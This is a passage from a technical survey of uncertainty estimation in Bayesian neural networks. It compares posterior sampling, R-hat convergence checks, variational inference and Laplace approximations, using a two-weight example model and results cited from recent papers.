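Another option is to remove duplicate weight settings before sampling, by restricting the weights to a region that contains one setting from each group of relabelled and sign-flipped settings. Wiese and colleagues prove that this restriction does not change the posterior predictive distribution. In the two-weight model, for example, one can require a > 0, which keeps one branch of the hyperbola. In a tanh network, one can flip signs until every outgoing weight is positive and then sort the units by bias. With 16 hidden units, this keeps one of every 16! × 2¹⁶ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁸) equivalent settings.

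The restriction makes little difference to the forecasts, but it helps in planning how many chains to run. That number depends on how many modes compute different functions, and there are far fewer of these than there are copies. Wiese and colleagues calculate the average number of independent chains needed to reach every such mode at least once. It is 5.5 for three modes that are equally easy to reach, and at least 20 if one of them attracts only 5% of chains.

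Constraining the weights can also affect sampling and training. Papamarkou and colleagues cite work in which constraints helped chains move around the posterior. They also cite experiments in which removing weight symmetries lowered the accuracy of small convolutional networks trained in the ordinary way but made no difference to larger ones.

Rescaling symmetry is harder to remove because rescaling the weights changes their prior density. Fixing b = 1 in the two-weight model leaves a one-weight regression that is easy to sample, but it gives the slope p a normal prior instead of the original K₀(|p|)/π. The forecasts stay the same only if the sampler uses the original prior for the slope.

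### From 700 weights to 218 million

Sommer and Rügamer's paper argues for sampling, and they chose its evidence to support that argument. Their most direct comparison uses the airfoil data and a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, which has fewer than 700 weights. They compared a deep ensemble of 10 or 35 networks, two Gaussian approximations, and ensemble-started sampling with 1 or 10 chains of 1,000 samples each. They gave each method the same 10 processor cores and repeated the runs with three random seeds. The ensemble needed 35 networks to match the LPPD of a single chain, and it took longer even though its networks trained in parallel. Sampling with 10 chains did better than any of the other methods.

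For larger networks, Sommer and Rügamer collect published results, the main ones of which are below.

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11.2 million | LPPD | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, photographs (Imagenette) | 22 million | LPPD | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
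| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | LPPD | −0.56 (weight averaging) | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model, spotting unfamiliar text | 218 million of 8 billion | AUROC | 0.80 (one trained network) | 0.95 |

AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one.

The comparison methods get weaker further down the table. The top two rows compare the image classifiers with deep ensembles, and the accuracies are almost the same (0.91 against 0.90 for the ensembles, and 0.77 for both). The 73-million-weight network is compared with stochastic weight averaging, which produces a single network by averaging weights from late in training, so part of its large gain may come from using many networks instead of one. In the language-model row, sampling made the loss on English text slightly worse (4.40 against 4.20) but improved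 the detection of unfamiliar text.

The table is therefore good evidence that sampling can produce useful forecasts from networks with tens of millions of weights. It is weaker evidence that sampling beats a deep ensemble at that scale, because only the top two rows compare the two. The accuracies are also modest, since networks like ResNet-18 usually reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 with standard training.

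### How many chains are enough

Kobialka and colleagues measured how LPPD improves as more chains are averaged, using a fully connected network on the airfoil data and a convolutional network on small images of clothing. LPPD levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains for both networks. Wiese and colleagues had run more than 1,200 chains and also seen performance level off early.

Kobialka and colleagues take this as a sign that a full description of the posterior is feasible, since a posterior scattered over many important regions should need many more chains. Their other experiments support the idea that wide networks have smoother posteriors. When they combined up to 10 million samples from 10,000 chains, the distributions of individual weights had fewer gaps in larger networks.

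But the levelling off has a simpler explanation. Suppose each chain's forecast is a random draw with mean μ and variance V. The average of K forecasts then has an expected squared error of

(μ − y)² + V/K

where y is the outcome. With 10 chains, only 10% of the avoidable error V is left, and with 20 chains only 5%, whether the posterior has three regions or a trillion. A plateau shows that more chains of the same kind would hardly change the forecast. It gives no information about regions that the procedure never reaches.

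*Connecting the Dots* gives a reason to expect few distinct regions. In a seven-layer network, the chains stayed in separate places in the first layer's weights but moved more and overlapped in the middle layers. Sommer and colleagues conclude that the chains only need to cover the distinct modes in the early layers.

### Cost, storage and exploration

According to Sommer and Rügamer, sampling now takes about as long as training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. Prediction is the larger computational burden, because every new input has to be run through every saved sample. They estimate that predicting with recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when 10 processor cores share the work.

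Storage also grows with the number of samples. A copy of the 73-million-weight network takes about 290 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 1,000 samples take about 290 gigabytes. Sommer and Rügamer argue that disks are cheap, and recommend saving nearly every sample and later compressing the collection into a small set that gives almost the same forecasts. They call this compression distillation, and it is still mostly a research proposal. They concede that the benefits of measuring epistemic uncertainty are still unclear for language models that write open-ended text.

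A more serious concern is that each chain explores only the area around its trained network. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee that chains on a large network have converged, but they argue that sampling is still a better approximation than the alternatives.

Step 5 gives every chain the same weight, but Bayes' rule weights each region by its posterior probability. The two weightings agree for regions that are relabelled copies of each other. For regions that compute different functions, the weight in the merged sample depends on how often training ends there. If a region holds 90% of the posterior probability but only half of the training runs end in it, the merged sample gives it 50%. Sommer and Rügamer mention reweighting the samples as a possible improvement.

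### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel and co-workers reported that Bayesian neural networks predicted worse than ordinary trained ones unless the sampler used a sharper distribution,

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

with a temperature T below 1. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures make "cold" posteriors. In the two-weight model, T = 0.1 has about the same effect on the slope as ten times as many observations, and cuts its standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.03. If cold posteriors predict better, something must be wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampler.

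In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which is training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image. They used Wenzel and co-workers' code to train image classifiers with and without augmentation, and got these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Normalisation inside the network | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
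|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

The cold posterior helped only when the network trained on augmented images. A plausible reason is that the extra copies carry information about the right function, but the likelihood still counts each image as one observation. The posterior is then too wide, and a lower temperature compensates. Sommer and Rügamer cite later work that also attributes the effect to the likelihood used for classification.

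This explains the effect but does not settle the choice, because the most accurate combination in the table, augmentation with a cold posterior, no longer has a clear interpretation as Bayes' rule. Izmailov and colleagues also found that lower temperatures made a small network more robust to noisy inputs, even without augmentation.

### R-hat for weights and for functions

The standard check on a set of chains is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Suppose there are M chains of N samples each. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let V be the variance of the M chain means, computed with M − 1 in the denominator. Then

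R-hat = √( ((N − 1)/N × W + V) / W )

If all chains sample the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. Statisticians used to accept R-hat values up to 1.1, but a 2021 revision by Vehtari and co-workers recommends a limit of 1.01. The revision also splits each chain in half, so that drift within a chain appears as a difference between its halves, and replaces the samples with their ranks.

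Take two long chains on opposite branches of the two-weight model. Suppose the weight a has mean +1 in one chain and −1 in the other, with variance 0.25 within each. The overall mean is 0, so V = (1² + 1²)/1 = 2 and

R-hat = √((0.25 + 2)/0.25) = √9 = 3

This run has failed badly by the usual standards. But the product ab has the same distribution on both branches, so its V is close to zero and its R-hat is about 1. The exact posterior is close to this stylised case. With plenty of data, the branch means are ±1.10, the variance is 0.23, and R-hat for a is 3.4.

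The R-hat of a weight also depends on where the chains start, how many there are, and the variance within each chain. Two chains with random starts land on the same branch half the time, and then the weight a has an R-hat of about 1 although neither chain has visited the other branch. When chains are split evenly between the branches, R-hat falls from 3 with two chains to 2.3 with 12, though each chain explores no better. If the variance within each chain were 4 instead of 0.25, two chains with the same gap between their means would have an R-hat of only 1.2.

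Sommer and colleagues found this last effect in real networks, where R-hat is lower in deeper layers because the chains vary more there. An average over all the weights can therefore make a whole network look converged when its first layer is not.

Software packages also use different formulas. Izmailov and colleagues used one that omits the square root and corrects for the number of chains, which gives 13 in the stylised case. With their three chains, a threshold of 1.1 on their formula corresponds to about 1.04 on the formula above.

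### Predictions that settle before the weights do

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on full data sets, regardless of the computation required, to learn what the posterior looks like. Their main network had 20 layers and classified CIFAR-10 images. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation because it raised the acceptance rate. They set the path length to π/2 times the prior standard deviation, which would give independent samples if the posterior were a normal distribution with the prior's width in every direction. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, this gave 70,248 steps per sample. They ran three chains on 512 specialised processors, at about an hour per sample. In total, this took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

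R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test images, and for 98% on film review classification. R-hat was also small for most of the weights, but very large for some. The chains had therefore mixed much better in function space than in weight space. For the same amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one, and Izmailov and colleagues concluded that a single chain can move through connected regions that contain many different functions.

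The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Near the peak at (1, 1), with 100 observations, the curvature is about 198 across the valley and 2 along it. In a Langevin chain with step size 0.001, the slope's correlation with its starting value falls by a factor of e in about 10 steps. The same drop takes about 1,000 steps for the position along the valley, and the chain takes about 10²⁴ steps to change branch. A run of 1,000 steps is therefore equivalent to about 50 independent draws of the slope but less than one of the position. The forecast depends only on the slope, so it can be nearly right when the weights are far from converged.

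Papamarkou and colleagues had drawn the same practical conclusion from small classification networks. Their chains did not converge to the weight posterior, but averaging the forecasts along a chain still gave accurate predictions. They suggest aiming for a good predictive distribution and treating an exact weight posterior as a less plausible goal.

Later work supports this aim but places more emphasis on running many chains. In the networks that Sommer and colleagues sampled, forecasts differed substantially between chains even when the combined forecast was well calibrated. Adding chains improved LPPD more than it improved the average error. It also corrected overconfident intervals so that they contained the outcome about as often as they should.

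The two findings may both be right. The networks in *Connecting the Dots* mostly had a few hundred weights, while the image classifier had about 270,000. Larger networks seem to have better connected posteriors. HMC paths of 70,000 steps also travel much further than the short chains of the ensemble-started method. Sommer and Rügamer add that the 2021 study could run only a few chains, and that more recent work on the same kinds of network found parallel chains more useful.

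### How a function-space check can mislead

The weights of a singular model can fail R-hat for harmless reasons. Computing R-hat on the outputs instead avoids these false alarms, but it can also hide real failures.

Computing R-hat on a network's outputs checks convergence only at the inputs the analyst chooses. Suppose a network contains a ReLU unit that contributes v × ReLU(x − 3), and all the test inputs are below 3. If v has mean +1 in one chain and −1 in another, with variance 0.25 within each, the unit still contributes zero at every test input in both chains. At x = 4, its contribution has an R-hat of 3. People most want reliable uncertainty estimates for inputs outside the range of the data, but a standard test set contains few of them.

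The chains may also agree because they all miss the same part of the posterior, and R-hat would be 1 even if that part held 30% of the probability. This can happen when chains start at trained networks, because training favours particular weight settings. For example, suppose every chain starts where a spare ReLU unit and another unit together compute what one unit could. The chains would agree even if most of the posterior lies where the spare unit contributes nothing to the output.

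Some analysts compute R-hat on simulated outcomes, which include the noise in the data, and this noise can also hide disagreement between chains. Suppose two chains give the function means of +0.5 and −0.5 at some input, each with variance 0.01. R-hat is 7.1 for the function, but only 1.2 for the simulated outcomes if the noise has variance 1.

Sommer and colleagues object to function-space R-hat for the opposite reason. They expect good chains to find different functions, so they think a check should not penalise chains for disagreeing. But disagreement shows that no single chain represents the posterior, and that the combined forecast depends on how much weight each chain gets. A high R-hat on the outputs is better read as a warning about the weighting than as proof that the forecast is bad.

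### Checks designed for neural networks

Sommer and colleagues propose checking each chain separately. One check splits a chain into four pieces and computes R-hat between them, layer by layer. In models that predicted well, R-hat was close to 1.1 or lower. Another check tracks the LPPD of a chain's average forecast as samples accumulate, and stops the chain when the LPPD is within a set tolerance of its recent average. For most chains the LPPD settled after a few samples, though on the two largest data sets it settled at different levels for different chains.

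These checks show whether a chain has stopped changing, but a stuck chain also stops changing, so it is worth comparing each chain with a simple baseline, as Sommer and colleagues did with the linear model. They also computed the running LPPD on the test set. An analyst who uses that running LPPD to decide when to stop or which chains to keep needs different held-out data for the final score.

Rügamer keeps the convergence check in weight space but corrects it for redundant units that split one unit's contribution. Suppose two copies of a ReLU unit divide its contribution, and one copy's share averages 0.3 in one chain and 0.7 in another, with variance 0.01 within each. R-hat for that share is 3, even though the two shares always add up to 1 and both chains therefore compute the same function. Rügamer reports that accounting for the variance from such splits makes the diagnostic reflect convergence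 more accurately. The theory behind it covers only ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

### Scoring samplers against a known answer

The checks so far compare chains with one another because the true posterior is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out the local learning coefficient, meaning the learning coefficient of the neighbourhood of one weight setting. A sampler that explores this neighbourhood correctly should recover the known value.

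The estimate comes from the average loss of the samples. Start a chain at a weight setting w* with minimal loss, add a Gaussian penalty that keeps the chain nearby, and flatten the likelihood by raising it to the power β = 1/log n. Then compute

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the chain − Lₙ(w*))

where Lₙ is the average negative log likelihood. In the two-weight model at slope 1, the excess loss is (ab − 1)²/2 and the slope has variance 1/(nβ) under the flattened posterior. The estimate is therefore ½, which is the correct learning coefficient. For a regular model with two weights it is 1.

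A Langevin chain run at half the largest stable step size overestimates the variance of the slope by a factor of two. Its estimate for the two-weight model is therefore 1, which would make this singular model look regular.

Hitchcock and Hoogland scored five samplers that use random subsets of the data, on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. They started the samplers either at the most degenerate settings, where a formula by Miki Aoyagi gives the coefficient, or at other optimal settings, where calculating it requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems. That calculation limited the second group of tests to networks with up to about 10,000 weights.

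Every sampler gave accurate estimates on average at some step size, but plain Langevin dynamics did so only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs diverged. The RMSProp and Adam versions, which divide each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. At (4, ¼) in the two-weight model, the gradient for b is 16 times the gradient for a, so b gets a step about 16 times smaller. This helps because the steep direction there is almost entirely along b.

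Every sampler was biased. Plain Langevin dynamics underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate settings and was accurate at the others, while the adaptive versions overestimated it at the less degenerate settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp partly because its failures are easy to spot. When the step is too large, its estimates rise far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights, whereas Adam's get worse gradually. On a small transformer trained on text, where the true coefficient is unknown, RMSProp gave consistent estimates during training and plain Langevin dynamics did not.

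The benchmark tests something that no comparison between chains can, but it tests only one number, which depends on the weights through the loss. In the two-weight model, a chain that moved correctly across the valley at (1, 1) but never along it would still give the correct value of ½. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a chain reaches other regions, and its networks are linear, so they lack the kinks and idle units of ReLU networks.

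## Approximating the weight posterior with a Gaussian

Predicting with posterior samples means running each new input through hundreds or thousands of saved weight settings. Fitting a single Gaussian to the posterior usually takes far less computation. Variational inference chooses the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The Laplace approximation trains the network in the ordinary way, centres the Gaussian on the trained weights, and takes the covariance from the curvature of the loss there.

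*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) shows that the inverse covariance of the best Gaussian equals the curvature of the negative log posterior averaged over that same Gaussian, while Laplace uses the curvature at one point. On a curved ridge the two approximations can differ a lot, and neither can take the standard form that singular learning theory gives for the posterior.

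### One Gaussian on a curved ridge

Minimising the KL divergence is equivalent to minimising the variational free energy,

F(q) = E_q[−log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

which rewards a close fit and charges for departing from the prior. F(q) exceeds the exact free energy by the KL divergence from q to the posterior. The most common version, mean-field inference, gives every weight its own independent normal distribution.

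In the two-weight model y = abx + noise, one can solve this problem by hand. Let a and b have means m_a and m_b and variances v_a and v_b, and let the least-squares slope be exactly 1. The expected loss is then, up to a constant,

(n/2) [(m_a² + v_a)(m_b² + v_b) − 2 m_a m_b + 1]

Adding the KL term and setting the derivatives to zero gives m_a = m_b = ±√(1 − 2/n) and v_a = v_b = 1/n for n > 2. With 100 observations, the Gaussian is centered on one branch at about (0.99, 0.99), and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1.

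The Gaussian's shape harms the forecasts, but missing the other branch does not. Along the valley, measured by (a − b)/√2, its standard deviation is 0.1, while the exact posterior's is 0.65. Across the valley it is too wide, so the slope ab has a variance of 0.0197, about twice the exact value. Because it treats the weights as independent, the Gaussian can only be round here. It has to be small to stay in the valley, and even then it covers settings where a and b are both too high.

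A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can align with the valley, and the best one has a standard deviation of 0.30 in that direction. It cannot be much wider because the valley curves, and moving a distance t from (1, 1) along the tangent lowers the slope by t²/2. As data accumulate, this standard deviation shrinks like n^(−1/4), while the length of the true valley stays the same.

When the branches are close together, the best Gaussian may be centered between them. If the least-squares slope is s > 0, the mean-field solution has nonzero means only when ns² > 1 + s. For s = 0.1, that takes more than 110 observations. With 100 observations, both means are zero, so the predicted slope is also zero, although the exact posterior mean of the slope is about 0.07.

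Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, found the same behaviour with an equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians. Even when they started the optimisation exactly on one component, the fitted Gaussian moved to the midpoint unless the components were more than about five standard deviations apart. In a neural network, the weights halfway between two equivalent weight settings usually compute a worse function. The paper's theory suggests that equivalent settings get closer together in wide networks with one hidden layer.

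### Wide networks that go back to the prior

Mean-field inference can also switch off hidden units. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a network with 50 tanh units to data on Boston house prices. In 39 of the units, the posterior for the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero and the posteriors for the incoming weights had returned to the prior.

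This happens because one small weight can remove a unit's effect on the output. For example, suppose a spare linear unit has ten uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, and there are 100 observations. The mean-field solution gives the unit's outgoing weight a variance of 0.001 and leaves its incoming weights with variances of 0.90, close to their prior variance of 1. Shrinking the one outgoing weight adds less KL divergence than shrinking all ten incoming weights.

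Spare units can legitimately be idle under the exact posterior, but Trippe and Turner showed that the method also prunes units that the data-generating network used. They simulated data from a 50-unit network and started the optimisation at its true weights. The method still switched units off, especially when there were few observations, which is when the posterior should be most uncertain about them.

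Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the network's width M grows. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian noise, an odd activation such as tanh, and layer outputs scaled by 1/√M. The KL divergence of the best q from the prior stays bounded as M grows, because the prior itself is a candidate and its misfit does not grow with M. A q with bounded KL divergence can move the average prediction by only an amount of order 1/√M.

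The two-weight model shows the mechanism if it has M units:

y = (1/√M) Σ aⱼbⱼ x + noise

Shifting the mean slope from 0 to μ adds at least √M μ to the KL divergence but raises the expected log-likelihood by at most nsμ, which does not depend on M. With 100 observations and s = 1, every weight has mean zero in the best mean-field solution once M exceeds about 9,800. The predicted slope then has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.99, whereas the exact posterior has a mean near 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

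Coker and colleagues saw the same thing in a network fitted to two observations, at −1 and +1. At widths above 1,000, its average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's. But they say their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width, and give a counterexample for activations that are not odd, including ReLU.

More recent work shows that wide mean-field models can fit data. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) trained mean-field posteriors for a 20-layer image classifier at up to 32 times its usual width. The classifier's activations are piecewise linear, so the theorem does not apply. Predictions averaged over the posterior were about as accurate as those of the single network at the posterior means.

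At 32 times the usual width, merging two separately trained posteriors by averaging their means and standard deviations worked poorly. Sampling weights from the merged posterior lost most of the accuracy that the averaged means had on their own. Averaging had cut the energy of each layer's output, relative to its input, by a factor of about four, while the weight noise stayed the same. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint between the two posteriors, and shrinking them by less nearer either one, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

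### Charging only once for equivalent weights

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, explain the pull towards the prior as a flaw in the accounting. Let q₀ be a mean-field approximation, and let q_mix be the mixture obtained by spreading it over all equivalent weight settings. Under certain conditions, the two fit the data equally well, but

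KL(q₀ ‖ prior) − KL(q_mix ‖ prior) = KL(q₀ ‖ q_mix)

The mean-field objective therefore penalises q₀ for concentrating on one of several equivalent weight settings, even though the choice among them doesn't affect its predictions. Kurle and colleagues call this penalty the invariance gap. It vanishes when q₀ equals the prior, so the optimiser can reduce it by moving q₀ towards the prior, even if q₀ then fits the data less well.

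For two well-separated branches the gap is only log 2, and it does not change as q₀ moves along its branch. Continuous symmetries cause larger errors. Kurle and colleagues study the model y = (1/K) Σ w_k + noise, whose output depends only on the average of the K weights. If the noise and the prior on the average both have variance 1, the exact posterior variance of the average after 100 observations is 0.0099 for every K. The mean-field approximation gives K/(100 + K), which is 0.5 for 100 weights and 0.99 for 10,000. Optimising the corrected objective recovers the exact posterior.

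Gelberg and colleagues apply the same idea to hidden units. They average q over all relabellings of the units and estimate the resulting KL term without listing every relabelling. In their experiments, this gave a better objective and better predictions than ordinary mean-field inference. The averaging helps by changing which q the optimiser selects. It does not change the predictions of any given q, because relabelling the units leaves the function unchanged.

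Both corrections are therefore function-space ideas, although the calculation stays in weight space. Neither corrects for rescaling. Gelberg and colleagues do not address it, and Kurle and colleagues' proof requires transformations that preserve volume and are compatible with the prior, as relabellings are. The hyperbola of the two-weight model therefore remains a problem.

### When a better objective gives worse predictions

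The exact posterior has the same learning coefficient λ for its free energy and its prediction error. Wei and Lau point out that a variational approximation q has two. Its smallest variational free energy grows like λ_vfe log n, and its prediction error falls like λ_vge/n. The two coefficients can differ because the identity that links the exact posterior's prediction error to its free energy fails for q, which does not come from applying Bayes' rule.

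In the two-weight model, the mean-field coefficients are:

| True slope | λ, exact posterior | λ_vfe | λ_vge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| 0 | ½ | ½ | 0.17 |

At slope 1, the mean-field free energy grows twice as fast as the exact one, because q has to shrink along the valley as well as across it. A full-covariance Gaussian has λ_vfe = ¾. The shrinkage along the valley doesn't affect the leading term of the prediction error, so λ_vge stays at ½. At slope 0, the approximation predicts better than the exact posterior because it tends to set the slope to zero, which is the correct value in this case.

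Wei and Lau call a case favourable if λ_vfe is larger than λ_vge, since a low free energy then limits the prediction error. Otherwise the prediction error can be large even when the gap between the variational and exact free energies is small. They cite Nakajima and Watanabe's results on linear networks, where either case can occur, depending on the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units and on the true function. For most networks nobody knows which case applies.

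Comparing two families of approximations by their objectives can mislead, even in a favourable case. Suppose the true and estimated slopes are both 0.1 and there are 100 observations. A mean-field Gaussian with learned variances reaches a free energy of 2.4, relative to the best fit, but predicts a slope of 0. Fixing the standard deviations at 0.01 gives a worse free energy of 8.3 but a more accurate predicted slope of 0.09.

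Trippe and Turner saw this pattern on real data. They compared Gaussians with fixed variances, learned variances and full covariance within each layer, where each family contains the one before it. On the yacht data set, the average log probability of held-out outcomes fell from −0.70 to −1.00 to −2.26. The full-covariance result is weaker evidence because they could not use the same variance-reduction method in training.

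### Whether deep networks need anything richer

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that a simple weight distribution is enough if the network is deep. Good predictions require the right distribution over functions, and several layers of independent weights can together produce a complicated one. They prove that the product of three matrices with independent random entries can have correlations between every pair of its entries. They also prove that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any posterior predictive distribution arbitrarily closely.

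The two-weight model shows that a good mean-field Gaussian approximation can exist. If a is fixed at almost exactly 1 and b has a mean of 0.986 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the distribution over slopes is almost exactly the posterior's. But variational inference would not choose this approximation, because its free energy is 7.4 when a has a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 5.6 for the round Gaussian with twice the correct slope variance. Minimising the free energy may therefore not find a good mean-field approximation even when one exists, and Coker and colleagues' theorem shows how poor the result can be.

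Farquhar and colleagues also found, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from small networks, that a diagonal covariance lost less information relative to a full one as the networks got deeper. In large convolutional networks, they found no significant difference between diagonal and richer versions of SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training visits. This is reasonable evidence that correlations between weights matter less in deep networks. It is not evidence about the pull towards the prior, because SWAG does not minimise the variational free energy.

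### Laplace and the directions that data cannot see

The Laplace approximation avoids the variational objective altogether, but the singular directions cause a different problem. For regression with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1/α, the usual Laplace covariance is

Σ = (G + αI)⁻¹, where G = Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ

Jᵢ is the row of derivatives of the network's output on training input i with respect to the weights. The Gauss–Newton matrix G equals n times the Fisher information matrix over the training inputs.

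*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) splits weight space into two sets of directions. The image of G contains the directions that change the training outputs to first order, and a direction with eigenvalue λᵢ has posterior variance 1/(λᵢ + α). The kernel contains the directions that leave them unchanged to first order. These have eigenvalue zero, so their variance stays at the prior value, 1/α. The kernel is large in modern networks. A network with 2,701 weights and 50 training outputs has a kernel of at least 2,651 dimensions.

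In the two-weight model with 100 observations, the trained weights are a = b = √0.99. The Gaussian has variance 1/199 along the image direction, (1, 1). Along the kernel direction, (1, −1), its variance is 1 regardless of the amount of data. Sampled Laplace draws weights from this Gaussian and runs the real network on them. A draw that moves a distance t along the kernel direction lowers the slope by t²/2. Since t has variance 1, these moves lower the average slope by 1/2.

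Linearised Laplace draws from the same Gaussian but replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the trained weights ŵ:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

Moving the weights along the kernel does not change f_lin on the training inputs, so only movement in the image contributes to the spread there. The results for the two-weight model are below.

| Method, 100 observations | Mean slope | Standard deviation of slope | Standard deviation along the valley |
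|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Variational, mean-field | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Variational, full covariance | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Laplace, sampled | 0.49 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Laplace, linearised | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The second approximation repairs the first because the covariance came from a linear model. The long straight tail along (1, −1) is harmless if the function is linear in the weights, but very harmful if it isn't.

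Kernel variance can also reflect real uncertainty. Suppose a unit again contributes v × ReLU(x − 3), but all the training inputs are below 3. The weight v then lies in the kernel, and linearised Laplace correctly gives the output at x = 4 the full prior variance of v. Linearisation thus removes the symmetry directions from the forecasts but keeps the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. The linearised network with Gaussian weights is also a Gaussian process, so predicting with it amounts to inference over functions.

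Roy and colleagues tested the explanation on image classifiers with 44,000 weights for the two MNIST data sets and 270,000 for CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies on held-out images:

| Data set | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

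On the first two datasets, sampled Laplace is close to guessing among the ten classes. It does better on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a much narrower prior to get usable samples, but that prior also shrinks the uncertainty almost to zero. They also found that sampled Laplace underfits less when more training data shrink the kernel, as their explanation predicts.

### The same function with different uncertainty

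A Laplace approximation also depends on which of several equivalent weight settings training reaches. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (4, ¼) compute the same function, so a method should give the same answer at both. Sampled Laplace gives a slope of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.71 at (1, 1), but 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.14 at (4, ¼), where the valley is straighter. Roy and colleagues call this a lack of reparametrisation invariance. Linearised Laplace gives nearly the same answer at both settings, with slope variances of 0.00995 and 0.00999.

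Roy and colleagues prove that linearised Laplace is invariant only for infinitesimal changes of the weights. Their method, Laplace diffusion, reaches a sample by many small random steps, taken only in image directions, and recomputes G at each one so that its path can follow the curve of the valley. Linearised Laplace corresponds to a single step. The diffusion runs the real network and still fits the data, as the accuracies above show. Its main drawback is that every step needs products with the full matrix G, and the diagonal and block approximations that reduce Laplace's computation break the invariance.

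### Laplace methods in 2026

Several recent methods fit the Gaussian to fewer weights. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the most practical Laplace variants treat only the last layer as uncertain. In the two-weight model, this means fixing a and fitting a Gaussian to b, which removes the valley and gives the slope the correct standard deviation of 0.10. In a real network, however, fixing the earlier layers also removes all uncertainty about them.

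The Gaussian in Miani's thesis has variance 1 in kernel directions and 0 in image directions, so under the linearised network the outputs have no uncertainty at training inputs and can have a lot at unfamiliar ones. Miani develops two algorithms that never store the full covariance matrix, and reports better-calibrated confidence than several established methods using the same memory. The method suits networks with far more weights than data, but in the two-weight model it would give the slope zero uncertainty after a single observation.

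Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, do the opposite and keep only the d image directions with the most curvature. They run the real network on the samples and increase d until 90% intervals contain 90% of held-out observations. They also compare the standard posterior with one that uses the mean loss over the data instead of the sum, which in effect counts the whole data set as one observation.

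On a one-dimensional regression with 50 observations, the standard posterior needed 31 directions and the mean-loss version needed 2. With 1,000 observations, they needed 43 and 2, and the standard posterior's average prediction had become visibly worse. On concrete-strength data, with a network of about a million weights, the mean-loss version needed 3 directions, while the standard posterior reached only about 60% coverage with 50 directions.

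These results support the claim that adding weak directions worsens a nonlinear network's forecasts, but they are weaker evidence for the mean-loss scaling. The intervals appear to include only the spread of the network's outputs, not observation noise, so they should miss most noisy outcomes once the function is well known. In the two-weight model with 100 observations, the exact 95% interval for the line at x = 1 contains only about 16% of new outcomes. Under the mean-loss scaling, the spread of the slope would stay near 0.8 regardless of the amount of data, so it would no longer measure the remaining uncertainty.

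The mean-loss scaling also worsened the output of a molecule generator with 1.6 million weights. Without weight uncertainty, 8,692 of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. With the mean-loss scaling, the number fell to 6,863 for one direction and 4,435 for three. The standard scaling left it almost unchanged.

Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, approximate the predictive distribution directly, without first approximating the weight posterior. The predictive probability of an outcome y′ is the ratio p(D, y′)/p(D), where D is the data. They add the model's own prediction to the data, refit, and apply Laplace's method to the integral in the numerator. The result depends on how much the likelihood, the prior density and the curvature change after refitting, and a large change in the fit means the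 prediction is uncertain.

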